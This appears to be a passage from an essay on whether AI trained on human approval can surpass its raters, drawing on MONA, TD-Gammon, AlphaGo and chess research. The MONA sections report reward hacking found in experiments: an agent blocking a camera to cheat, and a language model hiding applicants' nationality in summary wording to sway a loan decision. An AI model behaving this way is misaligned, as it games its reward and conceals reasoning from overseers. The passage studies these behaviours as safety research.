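Lindner and other researchers have proposed deliberately training agents on approval, knowing that the agents may miss moves like move 37 as a result. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) worry about reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They worry especially about hacks that take several steps, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting the fact that it is off. An agent trained on outcomes can learn the first step because it leads to reward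 later, even if no human understands the connection.

The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action with the highest immediate reward plus expected future rewards. MONA replaces the future rewards with somebody's opinion of the future. In position s, the agent should choose the action a that maximizes

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training never passes a later reward back to an earlier action. The overseer must also judge the action without seeing what it leads to. In Go, r_I is zero until the game ends, so a MONA agent would choose whichever move its rater thought most promising. Chatbot training is already close to this, as Lindner told Filan, because developers typically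 optimize one response at a time.

Farquhar and colleagues use the policy improvement theorem to compare their method, MONA, with imitation. If the approval equals the expected future reward when an expert takes over, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. They call this a one-step improvement and imitation a zero-step one. If the approval equals the expected future reward under optimal play, the agent is optimal. The method therefore has no built-in ceiling, and the agent's performance is limited only by the overseer.

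#### What they say about move 37

Farquhar and colleagues still expect MONA to miss some excellent moves. They write that move 37 "would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA", because no human overseer could have predicted how advantageous it was.

Filan disagreed with the example when he interviewed Lindner, saying that Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they had seen it. He thought a five-dan amateur would have rated it poorly, but a top professional in March 2016 might have rated it highly. Fan Hui was puzzled for ten seconds, which supports Filan's view. Later analyses in which the move gained very little also support it, because they make it doubtful that there was a large advantage for an overseer to miss.

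Lindner accepted most of this. He still thought an agent trained on approval would miss some exceptionally good Go moves, but that it could become significantly superhuman. Like Karpathy, he thinks judging is easier than producing. He often reads a student's research proposal and thinks it is excellent, though he would not have come up with it himself. When Filan pressed him on how far above its raters such an agent could get, he said it was very hard to tell.

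Filan proposed testing this with a Go program that plays like a five-dan amateur. The program's value function would serve as the approval, and the experimenters would see how much stronger than five-dan the trained agent becomes. A variant could let the evaluator look some moves ahead. Lindner called it a great experiment and thought it would no longer be very hard to run. The experiment would measure the gain from the second kind of rating, a known player's chance of winning, more directly than any argument about move 37 can.

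In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add that an agent can be novel and still make sense to humans. It could work faster and at a larger scale than people can, or explain a new idea until the overseer sees why it would work. A Go program could explain a move by showing the rater the line it expects. The paper concedes that explanations also let the agent try to persuade the overseer to approve something bad.

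#### What happened when the approval was noisy

To see how good the approval has to be, the researchers used a small simulated world called Camera Dropbox. An agent on a four-by-four grid gets 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going into the hole, so the agent is meant to deliver only one. It can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole.

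The researchers built the approval signal from the value function of a policy that delivers one box as intended, adding random errors of various sizes. They also varied how many steps of future reward the agent considered. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, which is pure MONA, the agent behaved as intended. As the errors grew, it needed a longer horizon to complete the task, and longer horizons made cheating more likely. Even with large errors, an intermediate horizon still gave good performance without cheating. Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but it cheated less than with very noisy approval.

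The result is encouraging about random errors in the ratings, but it is weaker evidence about a shared bias, because the errors did not consistently count against one kind of good move, as a rule about shoulder hits does. The value function was also nearly ideal before the researchers added errors to it, whereas a real overseer's opinion has to be learned from examples. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), an independent reproduction, tested learned approval. Its best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with ideal approval. These were small pilot runs, so better training might close much of the gap.

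#### Approval that depends on results

Letting the overseer see results would make the approval more accurate, but Farquhar and colleagues found that it can also bring the cheating back. In one of their tasks, a language model summarizes a loan application and then decides on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that the applicant's nationality, which the model was not supposed to use, predicted the correct decision perfectly, while cash flow, a legitimate factor, predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, using more critical wording for English applicants than for Welsh ones. The model trained with MONA did not learn to do this, and it reached about the best score possible without nationality.

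The researchers then changed the approval by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary and rewarding the summary according to the result. The model soon learned to hint at nationality again, this time to the frozen copy. This approval resembles the true chance of winning when the rater plays on, which guarantees an improvement in Go. The theorem still holds in the loan task, in that a summary with a hint earns more reward, but the reward counts a decision based on nationality as a success.

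In Go the reward can't be wrong in this way, because the final score is what the players want. The argument for MONA depends on tasks where the reward may be wrong. When an agent in such a task does something incomprehensible and scores well, it may have found a brilliant strategy, or it may have reached a situation where the reward is meaningless. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that people can always tell which, so they would rather reward neither. They also object to relying on a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, because the size of the drift isn't directly related to how dangerous the behavior is.

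Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the stakes. If a brilliant strategy gains 4 points and a disguised failure loses 50, rewarding both is worthwhile only when at least 93% of the incomprehensible strategies are brilliant. If a failure loses no more than a success gains, 50% is enough. Farquhar and colleagues present their method as preparation for much more capable systems. They don't recommend it for the systems of 2025, whose failures they consider limited and mostly detectable. For a Go program, their method would be a poor choice at any level of ability, because a strategy that only appears to win will lose the game.

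## Backgammon: one expert's scores against game results

In 1987, Gerald Tesauro and Terrence Sejnowski trained a neural network on Tesauro's judgments of backgammon moves, which is close to Karpathy's thought experiment about Go. Four years later, Tesauro trained two sets of identical networks, one on expert preferences and the other on the results of self-play. He then had the best network from each set play the other for 10,000 games.

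In backgammon, two players move fifteen checkers each in opposite directions around a track of 24 points. Dice rolls determine how far the checkers move, and the first player to take all their checkers off the board wins. A lone checker on a point is called a blot, and an opponent who lands on it sends it back to the start. Two checkers on a point keep the opponent from landing there, and several such points in a row form a blockade.

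The dice make it hard to look far ahead. There are 21 different rolls and about 20 legal ways to play each, so every turn multiplies the possible continuations by more than 400. Players and programs of the time relied mostly on judging positions, which made the game a good test of what a network can learn from a person's judgment alone.

### Scoring moves from −100 to +100

*A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, by Tesauro and Sejnowski, describes a database of 3,202 positions, each with a dice roll and the legal ways to play it. Tesauro, a strong player, scored moves from −100 for the worst possible to +100 for the best. The network learned to predict his scores, and in a game it played the legal move it scored highest. Unlike in Karpathy's version, there was only one rater, he judged moves instead of positions, and no reinforcement learning followed.

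Some of the scores reflected opinions other than Tesauro's. According to Tesauro and Sejnowski (1989), in *A Parallel Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, about 1,250 positions came from 1970s textbooks, and their scores tended to follow the textbook authors' opinions. Another thousand came from games Tesauro had played against himself. About 800 were positions the network had misplayed in its own games, so some of the ratings addressed the learner's mistakes.

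Tesauro couldn't score every legal move and left most of them unscored. A network trained only on the moves he scored would have learned little about the bad moves that experts don't bother to mention. Training therefore skipped an unscored move 75% of the time, or 92% if the roll was a double. The rest of the time, it gave the move a random score between −65 and +35. The average of these scores is −15, because a move that an expert passes over is more likely to be bad than good. With this crude method, the best network won 59% of its games against Gammontool, a commercial program of intermediate strength, while a network trained without the random scores won only 45%.

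The random scores also introduced a bias that approval training doesn't need to have. If Tesauro overlooked a brilliant move, the network learned that it was slightly bad, although nobody had considered and disliked it.

One of Tesauro and Sejnowski's networks found a move that they hadn't thought of and that they called by far the best. Early in a game, with a roll of 3-2, it left two blots that the opponent could hit only with the same number, a 4. That made a hit less likely than if two different numbers had worked, and it prepared a valuable point for the next turn. The move probably didn't reflect an understanding of this trick. One of the network's precomputed inputs was the chance of a blot being hit, and it had learned to keep that chance low.

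The discovery seems to conflict with their own version of the ceiling claim. They wrote in the same article that when learning depends only on a teacher's instructions, "the student cannot surpass the teacher, except perhaps in thoroughness and endurance". The exception is large, since greater consistency alone can make an agent stronger than its rater.

### Eleven games to nine

Tesauro played a 20-game match against one of the networks and lost 11–9. After reviewing the moves, he concluded that the network had been extremely lucky with the dice. It made no serious mistake in 11 of the games and won 6 of those. In each of the other 9, it made at least one blunder comparable to losing a piece in chess, yet it won 5. Tesauro thought it would normally win only one or two of those 9, which would have given it 7 or 8 wins out of 20. He estimated its expected score against experts at 35–40%.

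Eleven games are too few to show that the network was Tesauro's equal when it didn't blunder, but the analysis does show that it played well in typical positions and failed in unusual ones. The 1989 article traces several kinds of blunder to gaps in the database. For example, the network mishandled the end of the game when the opponent's checkers were still in the way, because nobody had systematically tried to include such positions.

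Adding an example didn't always fix a mistake. In one position, White was far behind in the race and had to hit an enemy blot or almost certainly lose. The network scored the hit at 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, but gave 0.98 to a move that made a good defensive point. Giving the second move a large negative score in the training data had no effect, because the network had learned from so many other examples that moves of this type were excellent. It learned the exception only after Tesauro had composed about twenty similar positions.

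More ordinary positions would not have helped much either. A network trained on a random half of the database did about as well against Gammontool as one trained on all of it. The database lacked examples of rare situations, and a human rater has to know that a situation is missing before adding it.

### Choices instead of scores

*Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* replaced the scores with choices. Tesauro trained networks on 400 games in which he had played both sides, teaching them to rank the move he had chosen above each alternative. Each network assigned a position a single number, and the difference between two numbers determined which position ranked higher, much as in the Bradley-Terry formula. In that respect, each network was an early reward model. But the preferences were the moves Tesauro had played, so the training was also close to imitation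 learning.

This worked better than scoring. The share of wins rose from 59% to 64% against Gammontool and from an estimated 35% to about 42% against Tesauro himself, partly because there were fewer blunders. Tesauro and Sejnowski had written that the earlier mistakes fell into clear categories with understandable causes. Tesauro now described an alarming fraction of them as seemingly random, and suspected that the random scores for unscored moves were partly to blame.

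Tesauro's program Neurogammon also learned from recorded expert games, using hand-crafted features (inputs describing what a human player would look for, such as the strength of a blockade). It won the backgammon tournament at the 1989 Computer Olympiad and beat Gammontool in 65% of their games. Tesauro estimated that human experts would beat Gammontool about 75% of the time.

### The same networks trained on results

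The 1991 comparison removed the features and gave every network the same raw description of the board, encoded in 198 numbers. One set of networks learned from expert preferences in more than 15,000 positions, while the other started with random weights and learned by playing against itself. *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1992) gives the full account.

The self-play networks learned by a method called temporal difference learning, which Sutton had introduced a few years earlier. After each move, training compares the network's new estimate of White's winning chance with the previous one and changes the weights w according to

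w_(t+1) − w_t = α (Y_(t+1) − Y_t) × [sum over k = 1 to t of λ^(t−k) ∇Y_k]

Y_t is the estimate for position t, and ∇Y_k is the direction in which changing the weights would most increase the estimate for position k. The learning rate α was 0.1 and λ was 0.7. Suppose White's estimated chance rises from 50% to 60% after a move. Training then slightly raises the estimate for the position before the move. It also raises the estimates for earlier positions, multiplying the weight adjustment by 0.7 for one step further back, 0.49 for two, and so on. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate.

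Tesauro didn't expect much from self-play. With random play on both sides, games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 for decent players, and the untrained networks beat the program Gammontool about 1% of the time. After 200,000 games, which took two weeks on an IBM workstation, the best self-play network beat Gammontool 66.2% of the time, while the best network trained on expert preferences beat it 59.4% of the time. When these two networks played each other for 10,000 games, the self-play network won 55%. Luck would typically move that percentage by only half a point, so it doesn't explain the result.

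The tests covered only the part of the game in which the two sides can still hit or block each other. Once a game became a pure race, Gammontool's algorithm played for both sides, because the expert data contained no races. This was fair to the expert-trained network, but it also helped the self-play network, which played races rather badly.

On 500 test positions, the expert-trained networks chose the expert's preferred move more often than the self-play networks did, even though they played worse. If the developers had judged the networks by agreement with the expert, they would have kept the weaker ones. Some of the extra agreement may have come from copying his arbitrary preferences or his mistakes.

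Expert training did, however, do as well as self-play near the end of a race, when all the checkers are in their home quadrants and a computer can calculate the best move exactly. Tesauro trained separate networks for this phase, and the self-play networks matched but did not beat those trained on about 1,700 of his own choices. The best play there is mostly obvious to a strong player, so his choices were presumably almost always right.

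The two kinds of training also produced different styles. The self-play networks tended to run and attack blots. The expert-trained networks built blockades, as the expert did, which often led to complicated positions that they misjudged. The expert could presumably handle these positions better. A blockade may therefore deserve a high rating if the expert finishes the game but a low one if the network does. Training on the network's own results avoids this mismatch.

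### What features and search added

Tesauro next gave the self-play networks Neurogammon's features. The conference version of *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* reports that the best of them beat Gammontool 73% of the time and Neurogammon nearly 60%. Together with the earlier results, this gives four combinations, with the share of games won against Gammontool:

| | Trained on expert play | Trained on self-play results |
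|---|---|---|
| **Raw board only** | 59.4% | 66.2% |
| **With hand-crafted features** | 65% (Neurogammon) | 73% |

The second row is a looser comparison than the first, because Tesauro did not design it as a matched experiment. Its self-play network had 80 internal units, twice as many as the largest network in the first row, and trained on more than 300,000 games. Even so, the features seem to have added about as much as self-play did, six or seven percentage points in each column. The features came from human experts, so the program still used expert ideas about what to look at on the board, even though its reward did not come from expert opinion.

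TD-Gammon, the program that grew out of this work, then played some of the world's best players. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) gives the results in points, since a win can count double or more. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games in late 1991, about a quarter of a point per game. Version 2.0 lost 7 points over 38 games in 1992. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a two-time world champion, by one point after leading until the last game.

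These matches are too short to measure the progress between versions. Even if every game counted for one point, luck would typically move the total over 40 games by about six points. The matches are better evidence that the program could compete with these opponents. Robertie thought it was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans. He also thought its steadiness would make it the favorite in a long session, since even the best players get tired and careless.

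Version 2.0 also looked ahead to the opponent's reply and had trained for much longer than its predecessor, so the matches don't show how much each change helped. *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) roughly separates the effects, reporting that the program's judgment rivaled that of human experts without lookahead and surpassed the best players with shallow lookahead. Boyan's thesis (1992) confirmed Tesauro's findings, and by 2002 at least two other neural network programs also appeared to be superhuman.

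### The opening that experts gave up

For about thirty years, experts had agreed that a player opening with 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 should use the 1 to move a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point, which is called slotting. The lone checker there has a high chance of being hit, but if it survives, the player can cover it next turn and hold one of the best points on the board. TD-Gammon preferred to use the 1 to split the two checkers at the far end of the board, moving one from the 24 point to the 23 point.

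Robertie published TD-Gammon's analysis in a 1992 magazine article. A few top players tried splitting and did well in tournaments, and others followed. By 1995, according to Tesauro, slotting with these rolls had virtually disappeared from tournaments.

This is a better example of a harmful shared bias than AlphaGo's move 37, because one game in five begins with this decision. The opening roll can't be a double, so there are 15 equally likely rolls, and three of them present the choice. The text of Tesauro's article gives no figure for the difference between the two plays. It may be small, since a tempting but slightly inferior opening can survive for decades if it loses very little.

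The networks show how such a bias passes from expert to program. Tesauro and Sejnowski listed slotting, particularly on the 5 point, among the tactics that their network had learned from the expert's 1987 scores. The self-play networks of 1991, which learned from game results instead, preferred splitting to slotting. Their training would not have favored slotting if it led to losses.

### Sylvester's double four

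In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled a double four, which allowed him to move four checkers four points each. He used two of them to hit a blot and make his 4 point. He moved the other two from his 11 point to his 7 point, which strengthened his blockade. Three world-class commentators, including Robertie, approved of the play.

TD-Gammon also hit the blot, but it used the other two fours to move the pair of checkers on its 21 point, in the opponent's home board, to its 17 point. By traditional standards this was wrong on both counts, because experts considered the 21 point a better defensive position than the 17 point, and the 7 point a better place for a blockade than the 11 point. But in TD-Gammon's later analysis, its own play was better by nearly a tenth of a point. If every game counted for one point, that would be about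 five percentage points of winning chance, a substantial error for a world-class player.

Sylvester's play was a nearly perfect test of expert approval. The experts endorsed the weaker play at the event, years before TD-Gammon's analysis. Nobody seems to have asked them about the alternative, though. Tesauro says that traditional thinking would reject it, which is plausible, but a commentator who had seen it on the board might have found something to like. If the three experts had compared the two plays, a program trained on their judgment would most likely have learned to prefer the weaker one.

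### How a rollout works, and who is checking whom

The verdicts on slotting and on Sylvester's play both come from a method called a rollout. A computer sets up the position after each candidate play and finishes the game thousands of times with different dice, playing both sides. The play with the better average result is judged the better one. If each game counts for one point and the computer plays 5,000 games after each of two moves, luck typically shifts the difference between the averages by about 0.02 points. A gap of nearly a tenth of a point is therefore very unlikely to be due to luck.

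The more serious worry is that TD-Gammon both recommended the moves and played out the games that confirmed them. A rollout estimates what a move is worth if TD-Gammon then plays both sides. The program might favor splitting because it plays the resulting running games well, and undervalue slotting because it doesn't make full use of the resulting blockades. A human who is good at blockades could then be right to slot.

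A rollout is still much better evidence than the program's direct estimate of a position, because it uses such estimates to choose moves but counts who wins the games. TD-Gammon's direct estimates were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, as large as the entire difference in Sylvester's position.

Errors in the estimates also tend to cancel when the program chooses between similar positions. In Tesauro's example, two candidate moves have true winning chances of 84.6% and 84.0%. A network that estimates them at 71.9% and 62.1% still picks the right move, despite its large errors. Estimates of 84.2% and 84.3% would be far more accurate but lead to the wrong choice. Mistakes during the rollout can also cancel if they affect both moves' results about equally.

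Experience with weaker programs supports this. Players had been doing rollouts with Expert Backgammon, a commercial program that didn't play at expert level. The consensus was that its results were reliable for most ordinary checker moves, but less so for decisions about doubling the stakes. By 1995, most experts trusted TD-Gammon's rollouts almost without exception.

Some of that trust may have been deference. Kit Woolsey, one of the top players of the period, studied dozens of TD-Gammon's games and concluded that its positional judgment was far better than his own, but he too relied on computer rollouts for difficult decisions. The tournament successes of players who switched to splitting are evidence independent of the program's play, although nobody controlled for those players' skill. The experts probably did err in the direction the revised openings suggest, but the estimated size of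 their error depends on how well TD-Gammon played the rest of the game.

### Why the expert-trained networks fell short

The 55–45 match does not directly show that expert approval limits a program. A program at that limit would play at least roughly as well as its rater, and none of Tesauro's expert-trained networks did. Networks that learned from his choices won about 42% of their games against him. The expert-trained network of 1991 won 59.4% against Gammontool, where an expert would have won about 75%.

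This shortfall of almost 16 points is more than twice the 6.8-point gap between the two 1991 networks. If the expert-trained network had closed even half the distance to a typical expert, it would have beaten Gammontool slightly more often than the self-play network did. The expert's errors may therefore have played no part in the result.

The self-play network had the same design and inputs as the network trained on the expert's scores, yet it played better, so neither the size of the network nor its information about the board explains the weaker play. The two networks differed in their training, and the self-play network had far more of it. At 50 to 60 positions a game, 200,000 games contain at least 10 million positions, compared with about 15,000 in the expert data.

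The game results could carry more information in total than the expert's choices, although each choice carried more than a single result. Picking one move out of twenty conveys at most about 4.3 bits, so 15,000 choices convey at most 65,000 bits. A win or a loss conveys at most one bit, so 200,000 games can convey up to 200,000 bits. The results also came from positions that the network had reached, including those that followed its own blunders, and the expert data covered those positions worst.

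A network did learn some errors from experts, such as slotting. But in the 1980s, Tesauro's networks lost mainly because they made blunders that he would have avoided.

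## Go and chess programs built on human judgment

Tesauro's backgammon networks learned mostly from one expert. Developers of Go and chess programs have had far more human judgment to draw on, because players have recorded millions of games and annotated many of them. Some programs copied the recorded moves, and others learned from the marks that annotators gave to moves and positions. An older design evaluates positions with a hand-written formula. Nearly all of these programs also used game results, so human judgment alone doesn't explain their strength.

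### The same Go network trained on human games

The closest counterpart in Go to Tesauro's 1991 experiment is a network that Silver and colleagues trained on amateur games from KGS, an online Go server. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero soon became the stronger player. After three days of training, the network predicted 60.4% of the moves in KGS games it had not seen.

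The paper plots both programs on the Elo scale but gives no number for the gap between them. On that scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

Both programs searched for about 0.4 seconds per move, so search doesn't explain the difference. Both also learned from results, since the human-trained network learned to predict who won the amateurs' games as well as to copy their moves. The experiment therefore shows that the network learned less from amateur games than AlphaGo Zero learned from its own. It is only indirect evidence about approval reward, because nobody rated the moves.

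The human-trained network's poorer predictions of who would win would also have misled its search. (One sentence in the paper claims the opposite, but the paper's own table of errors contradicts it.)

Another reason human records are a poor source of results is that neighboring positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) tried training the first AlphaGo's value network on KGS games. Its error was 0.19 on games from the training data but 0.37 on new ones, because it had memorized who won. At about 200 moves a game, the 30 million KGS positions that AlphaGo's policy learned from would contain only about 150,000 separate results.

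DeepMind then had a policy network play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each. The value network's error was now almost the same on positions it had trained on (0.226) and on new ones (0.234). Approval reward would also avoid overfitting of this kind, because a rater would judge each position separately, but it would be hard to find anyone willing to judge 30 million positions.

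### What a human start cost AlphaGo

Later versions of AlphaGo relied less and less on people. In the table, playouts are quick games that the program plays to the end during its search, and features are facts about the position that the developers computed for the network in advance.

| Version | What came from people | What came from game results | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, 2015 | Policy used in the search, policy for playouts, features | Value network | 3,144 |
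| AlphaGo Lee, 2016 | The same, with a larger policy network | Value network, trained on stronger self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | Starting weights, policy for playouts, features | All later training of the network | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | The rules of the game | All training | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Master is the most interesting of these programs for the ceiling claim. Its network first learned to copy human moves, then learned from results, and the program beat the strongest professionals 60–0 in online games. Learning from people first clearly didn't keep it near their level. It lost to AlphaGo Zero by 11 games to 89, roughly what a gap of 327 Elo points predicts, so starting from human moves may have weakened it somewhat. But by then both programs were far stronger than any human.

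AlphaGo Zero's better-known 100–0 win against the version that beat Lee Sedol is a worse measure of how much human data held AlphaGo back, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. To measure the network's effect, Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same self-play games. A more modern type of network added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and the value function in a single network added about 600 more. These changes had nothing to do with human data, and they could account for most of the difference between the two programs.

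### A chess model stronger than the players it copied

A chess program trained only to copy people has outplayed all the players it copied. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on game transcripts from the chess site Lichess, which had recorded about a billion games between January and October 2023. One network learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300 and a third from those up to 1500. Each learned to predict the next character of a transcript, as a language model does. The networks were given neither a board nor the rules, and a network forfeited a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

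The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, though the paper elsewhere gives the first a rating of about 1450. Even at 1450, the first network would score about 93% against the best players it had learned from, who were rated 450 points lower. The third network did not surpass the players it had learned from.

These ratings are somewhat indirect. The networks played 300 games each against three levels of Stockfish, not against people, and Stockfish's own ratings came from games against the human-like Maia programs. But the margins, especially the first network's, are too large for the indirect method to explain.

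#### Why copying can lead to better play

The result depends on how the program picks its moves. Suppose k players contribute equally to the data and the network learns to predict them perfectly. It then gives each move the average of the probabilities that the k players give it. If it picks moves at random with those probabilities, its expected reward R is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best player's:

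R(network) = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_k) / k ≤ the largest of R_1, …, R_k

To do better, the program has to favor the most likely moves more strongly than the players did. Developers control this with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the program picks moves with the probabilities it has learned, and near 0 it almost always plays the most likely move. Zhang and colleagues got their best results at 0.001.

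An invented example shows how much this can help. One player always finds the best move in the opening but plays at random in the endgame, and another does the reverse. Half of the positions are openings and every position has 20 legal moves, so each player finds the best move 52.5% of the time. In every position, the network gives the best move a probability of 52.5% and each of the other moves 2.5%. It finds the best move no more often than either player if it picks moves at random according to these probabilities, but every time if it always picks the most likely move.

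The real networks improved in the same way, but much less. In 100 games played by the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. It also raised the network's chance of winning after each move by an average of 2.15 percentage points. Most of that gain came from a small share of positions, presumably ones where the players were prone to blunders.

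#### When copying stops helping

The method works only if the players make different mistakes, because a low temperature reinforces a shared bias. Zhang and colleagues think the third network failed because of a lack of variety. In their view, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random errors.

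To check this, they measured how much the players' moves varied in positions that came up at least 100 times. Moves by players rated up to 1500 varied less than those by players rated up to 1300, which varied less than those by players rated up to 1000. That fits the explanation, but most positions after about move 16 occur only once, so the measure leaves out nearly all of the middle game. Stronger players also agree more often because they find the right move more often, so less variety doesn't necessarily mean more shared errors.

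The networks themselves may have been part of the problem. The first two reached about the same level, although the best players in one set of games were rated 300 points higher than those in the other. Perhaps a network of that size that isn't given the board position can't get much beyond a rating of 1500, whatever games it is trained on. Training a larger network on the same three sets of games would help distinguish between the two explanations.

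Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts could not devise. A move like AlphaGo's move 37, which people almost never play, would be even rarer at a low temperature. But the experiment does show that a program that learns only from people can be better than they are. A reward model trained on many raters' judgments benefits from the same averaging.

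In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can surpass its sources, which they call skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. Denoising is the averaging out of errors, as in the chess experiment. They tested all three with simulated experts who knew different parts of a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, and found that several kinds of diversity in the data helped the model outdo the experts. This supports the chess explanation's point about variety, but it doesn't show why the third chess network failed.

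### Human suggestions inside AlphaGo's search

In its match games, AlphaGo used predictions of human moves only as suggestions for its search. The policy network that made these predictions had learned from KGS games and correctly predicted 57.0% of human moves it hadn't seen, compared with 44.4% for the best result from other research groups. Silver, Huang and colleagues found that small improvements in this accuracy made the program much stronger.

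They also trained a copy of the network further on the results of self-play. Without any search, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. It won 85% against Pachi, a search program that had reached the rank of amateur 2-dan on KGS. An earlier network that learned only from human moves had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

AlphaGo played worse when its search used the stronger policy than when it used the one trained on human moves. Silver, Huang and colleagues suggest that people consider a varied set of promising moves, while training on game results concentrates on the single best one. A policy that nearly always plays one move may be excellent on its own, but it gives a search few alternatives to check.

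This matters because AlphaGo's search chooses which move to look at partly by a bonus, which grows with the probability the policy gives the move and with the number of lines already tried. Suppose, with invented figures, that the constant c in the bonus formula is 5 and that an untried move needs a bonus of 0.11 to get a first visit. If the human-trained policy gives the move a probability of 5%, its bonus passes 0.11 as soon as the search begins. If the stronger policy puts so much probability on another move that this one gets only 0.01%, the search must try about 48,000 lines before it looks at the move once. If this is the best move, the human-trained policy is much more useful to the search, even though it is the weaker player.

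Human habits helped the first AlphaGo consider a variety of moves, but AlphaGo Zero later got variety without imitating people. During self-play, its search replaced a quarter of the policy's probability at the current position with random noise, so any legal move had some chance of a visit. Its policy also learned to match how the search had divided its visits among several moves, instead of learning only which moves had won.

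For evaluating positions, however, AlphaGo played better with a value function based on games played by the policy trained on game results than with one based on games played by the human-trained policy. The best combination therefore used the human-trained policy to suggest moves and a value function based on self-play to evaluate the resulting positions.

Karpathy's thought experiment reverses this by putting human judgment where AlphaGo used its value function. The weaker value function learned from games between human-like programs, not from anyone's opinion of a position, so comparing the two value functions doesn't prove that this would fail. A strong professional's judgment of some positions might be more accurate than the results of such games. But the comparison does suggest that human judgment can be more useful for proposing moves than for evaluating them, so we can't infer its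 quality in one role from its quality in the other.

### Learning from exclamation marks and question marks

Chess annotators have long marked very good moves "!!" and very poor ones "??", with "!", "!?", "?!" and "?" in between. Other symbols show which side stands better in a position and by how much. In *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations*, Wirth and Fürnkranz used these symbols to train a chess program. Training on them is closer to approval reward than training a program to copy moves.

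The annotations came from a commercial database of more than five million games, of which 86,767 were annotated, many by grandmasters. The annotators had as much time as they wanted and could consult colleagues, books or computers. They usually also knew how the game had ended, so their ratings were probably much better informed than labellers' quick judgments would be.

If an annotator marks one move "?!" and an alternative in the same position "??", the program should learn to score the position after the first move higher than the position after the second. Wirth and Fürnkranz extracted 190,143 usable comparisons of this kind. A position in the middle of an exchange can be misleading because one side is briefly a piece down, so they had an engine play each line forward until no obvious captures were left and compared the resulting positions.

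They used the comparisons to set the weights of 16 features in Cuckoo, a strong open-source engine. The features include material, king safety, and pawns that no enemy pawn can stop. Training adjusted the weights so that the preferred position got the higher score as often as possible. Cuckoo's search stayed the same, so any change in strength came from the weights.

The new versions were clearly better than one that picked random weights for every evaluation, which had an Elo rating of 2332. They also got stronger with more training data, so the program did learn something from the annotators. But all of them were well below the original Cuckoo, which was rated 2966.

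The weaker play can't simply be blamed on the annotators, because the new evaluation didn't match their judgments especially well. On comparisons held back from training, it rated the annotator's preferred position higher 65.1% of the time. The original Cuckoo, which had never been trained on the annotators' marks, did so 66.2% of the time. A small neural network managed 68.7%, but Wirth and Fürnkranz could not easily plug it into the engine. As in backgammon, agreement with experts was a poor guide to playing strength, since the two versions of Cuckoo matched the annotators about equally often but the retrained one played worse.

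#### What annotators leave out

The same researchers, Wirth and Fürnkranz, later added the symbols for positions. In *Preference Learning from Annotated Game Databases* (2014), they obtained 5.05 million comparisons from these symbols by pairing positions within the same game. They didn't compare positions across games, because one annotator may call an advantage decisive that another would call moderate.

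Ratings of positions produced much stronger play than ratings of moves, and using both was no better than using positions alone. This seems to support Karpathy's version of approval training, in which labellers compare board states, though some of the advantage may have come from the larger amount of data. A tenth of the games yielded about 500,000 comparisons of positions, while all of the games yielded only 190,000 comparisons of moves.

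Adding more games stopped helping soon after that, though. Programs that learned from a tenth of the games were nearly as strong as those that learned from all of them, and both still fell short of the original Cuckoo. Wirth and Fürnkranz noticed that the learned evaluations undervalued material. Annotators mark positions they find interesting, and they rarely mark one where a player has simply lost the queen. A program that learns only from their marks may therefore never learn how bad losing a queen is.

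To test this explanation, the researchers added artificial positions with an overwhelming material advantage for one side, and the programs improved. Tesauro had run into the same problem with the backgammon moves he left unscored. Developers who deliberately collect approval can avoid it by choosing the positions themselves and including the boring ones.

Annotators often write comments as well. *SentiMATE* (2019) used natural language processing to learn chess from whether the commentary on a move was positive or negative. Comments contain more information than a question mark, but they are harder to turn into a score. "A brave decision" might praise a good move or politely describe a bad one. Comments also presumably have the same gaps as the marks, since people write about the moves that interest them.

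### Deep Blue and hand-written evaluation

Cuckoo's programmer had tuned its original weights by hand, so they also came from human judgment. The tournament compared two ways of using human chess knowledge, and writing it into a formula worked better than learning it from annotations.

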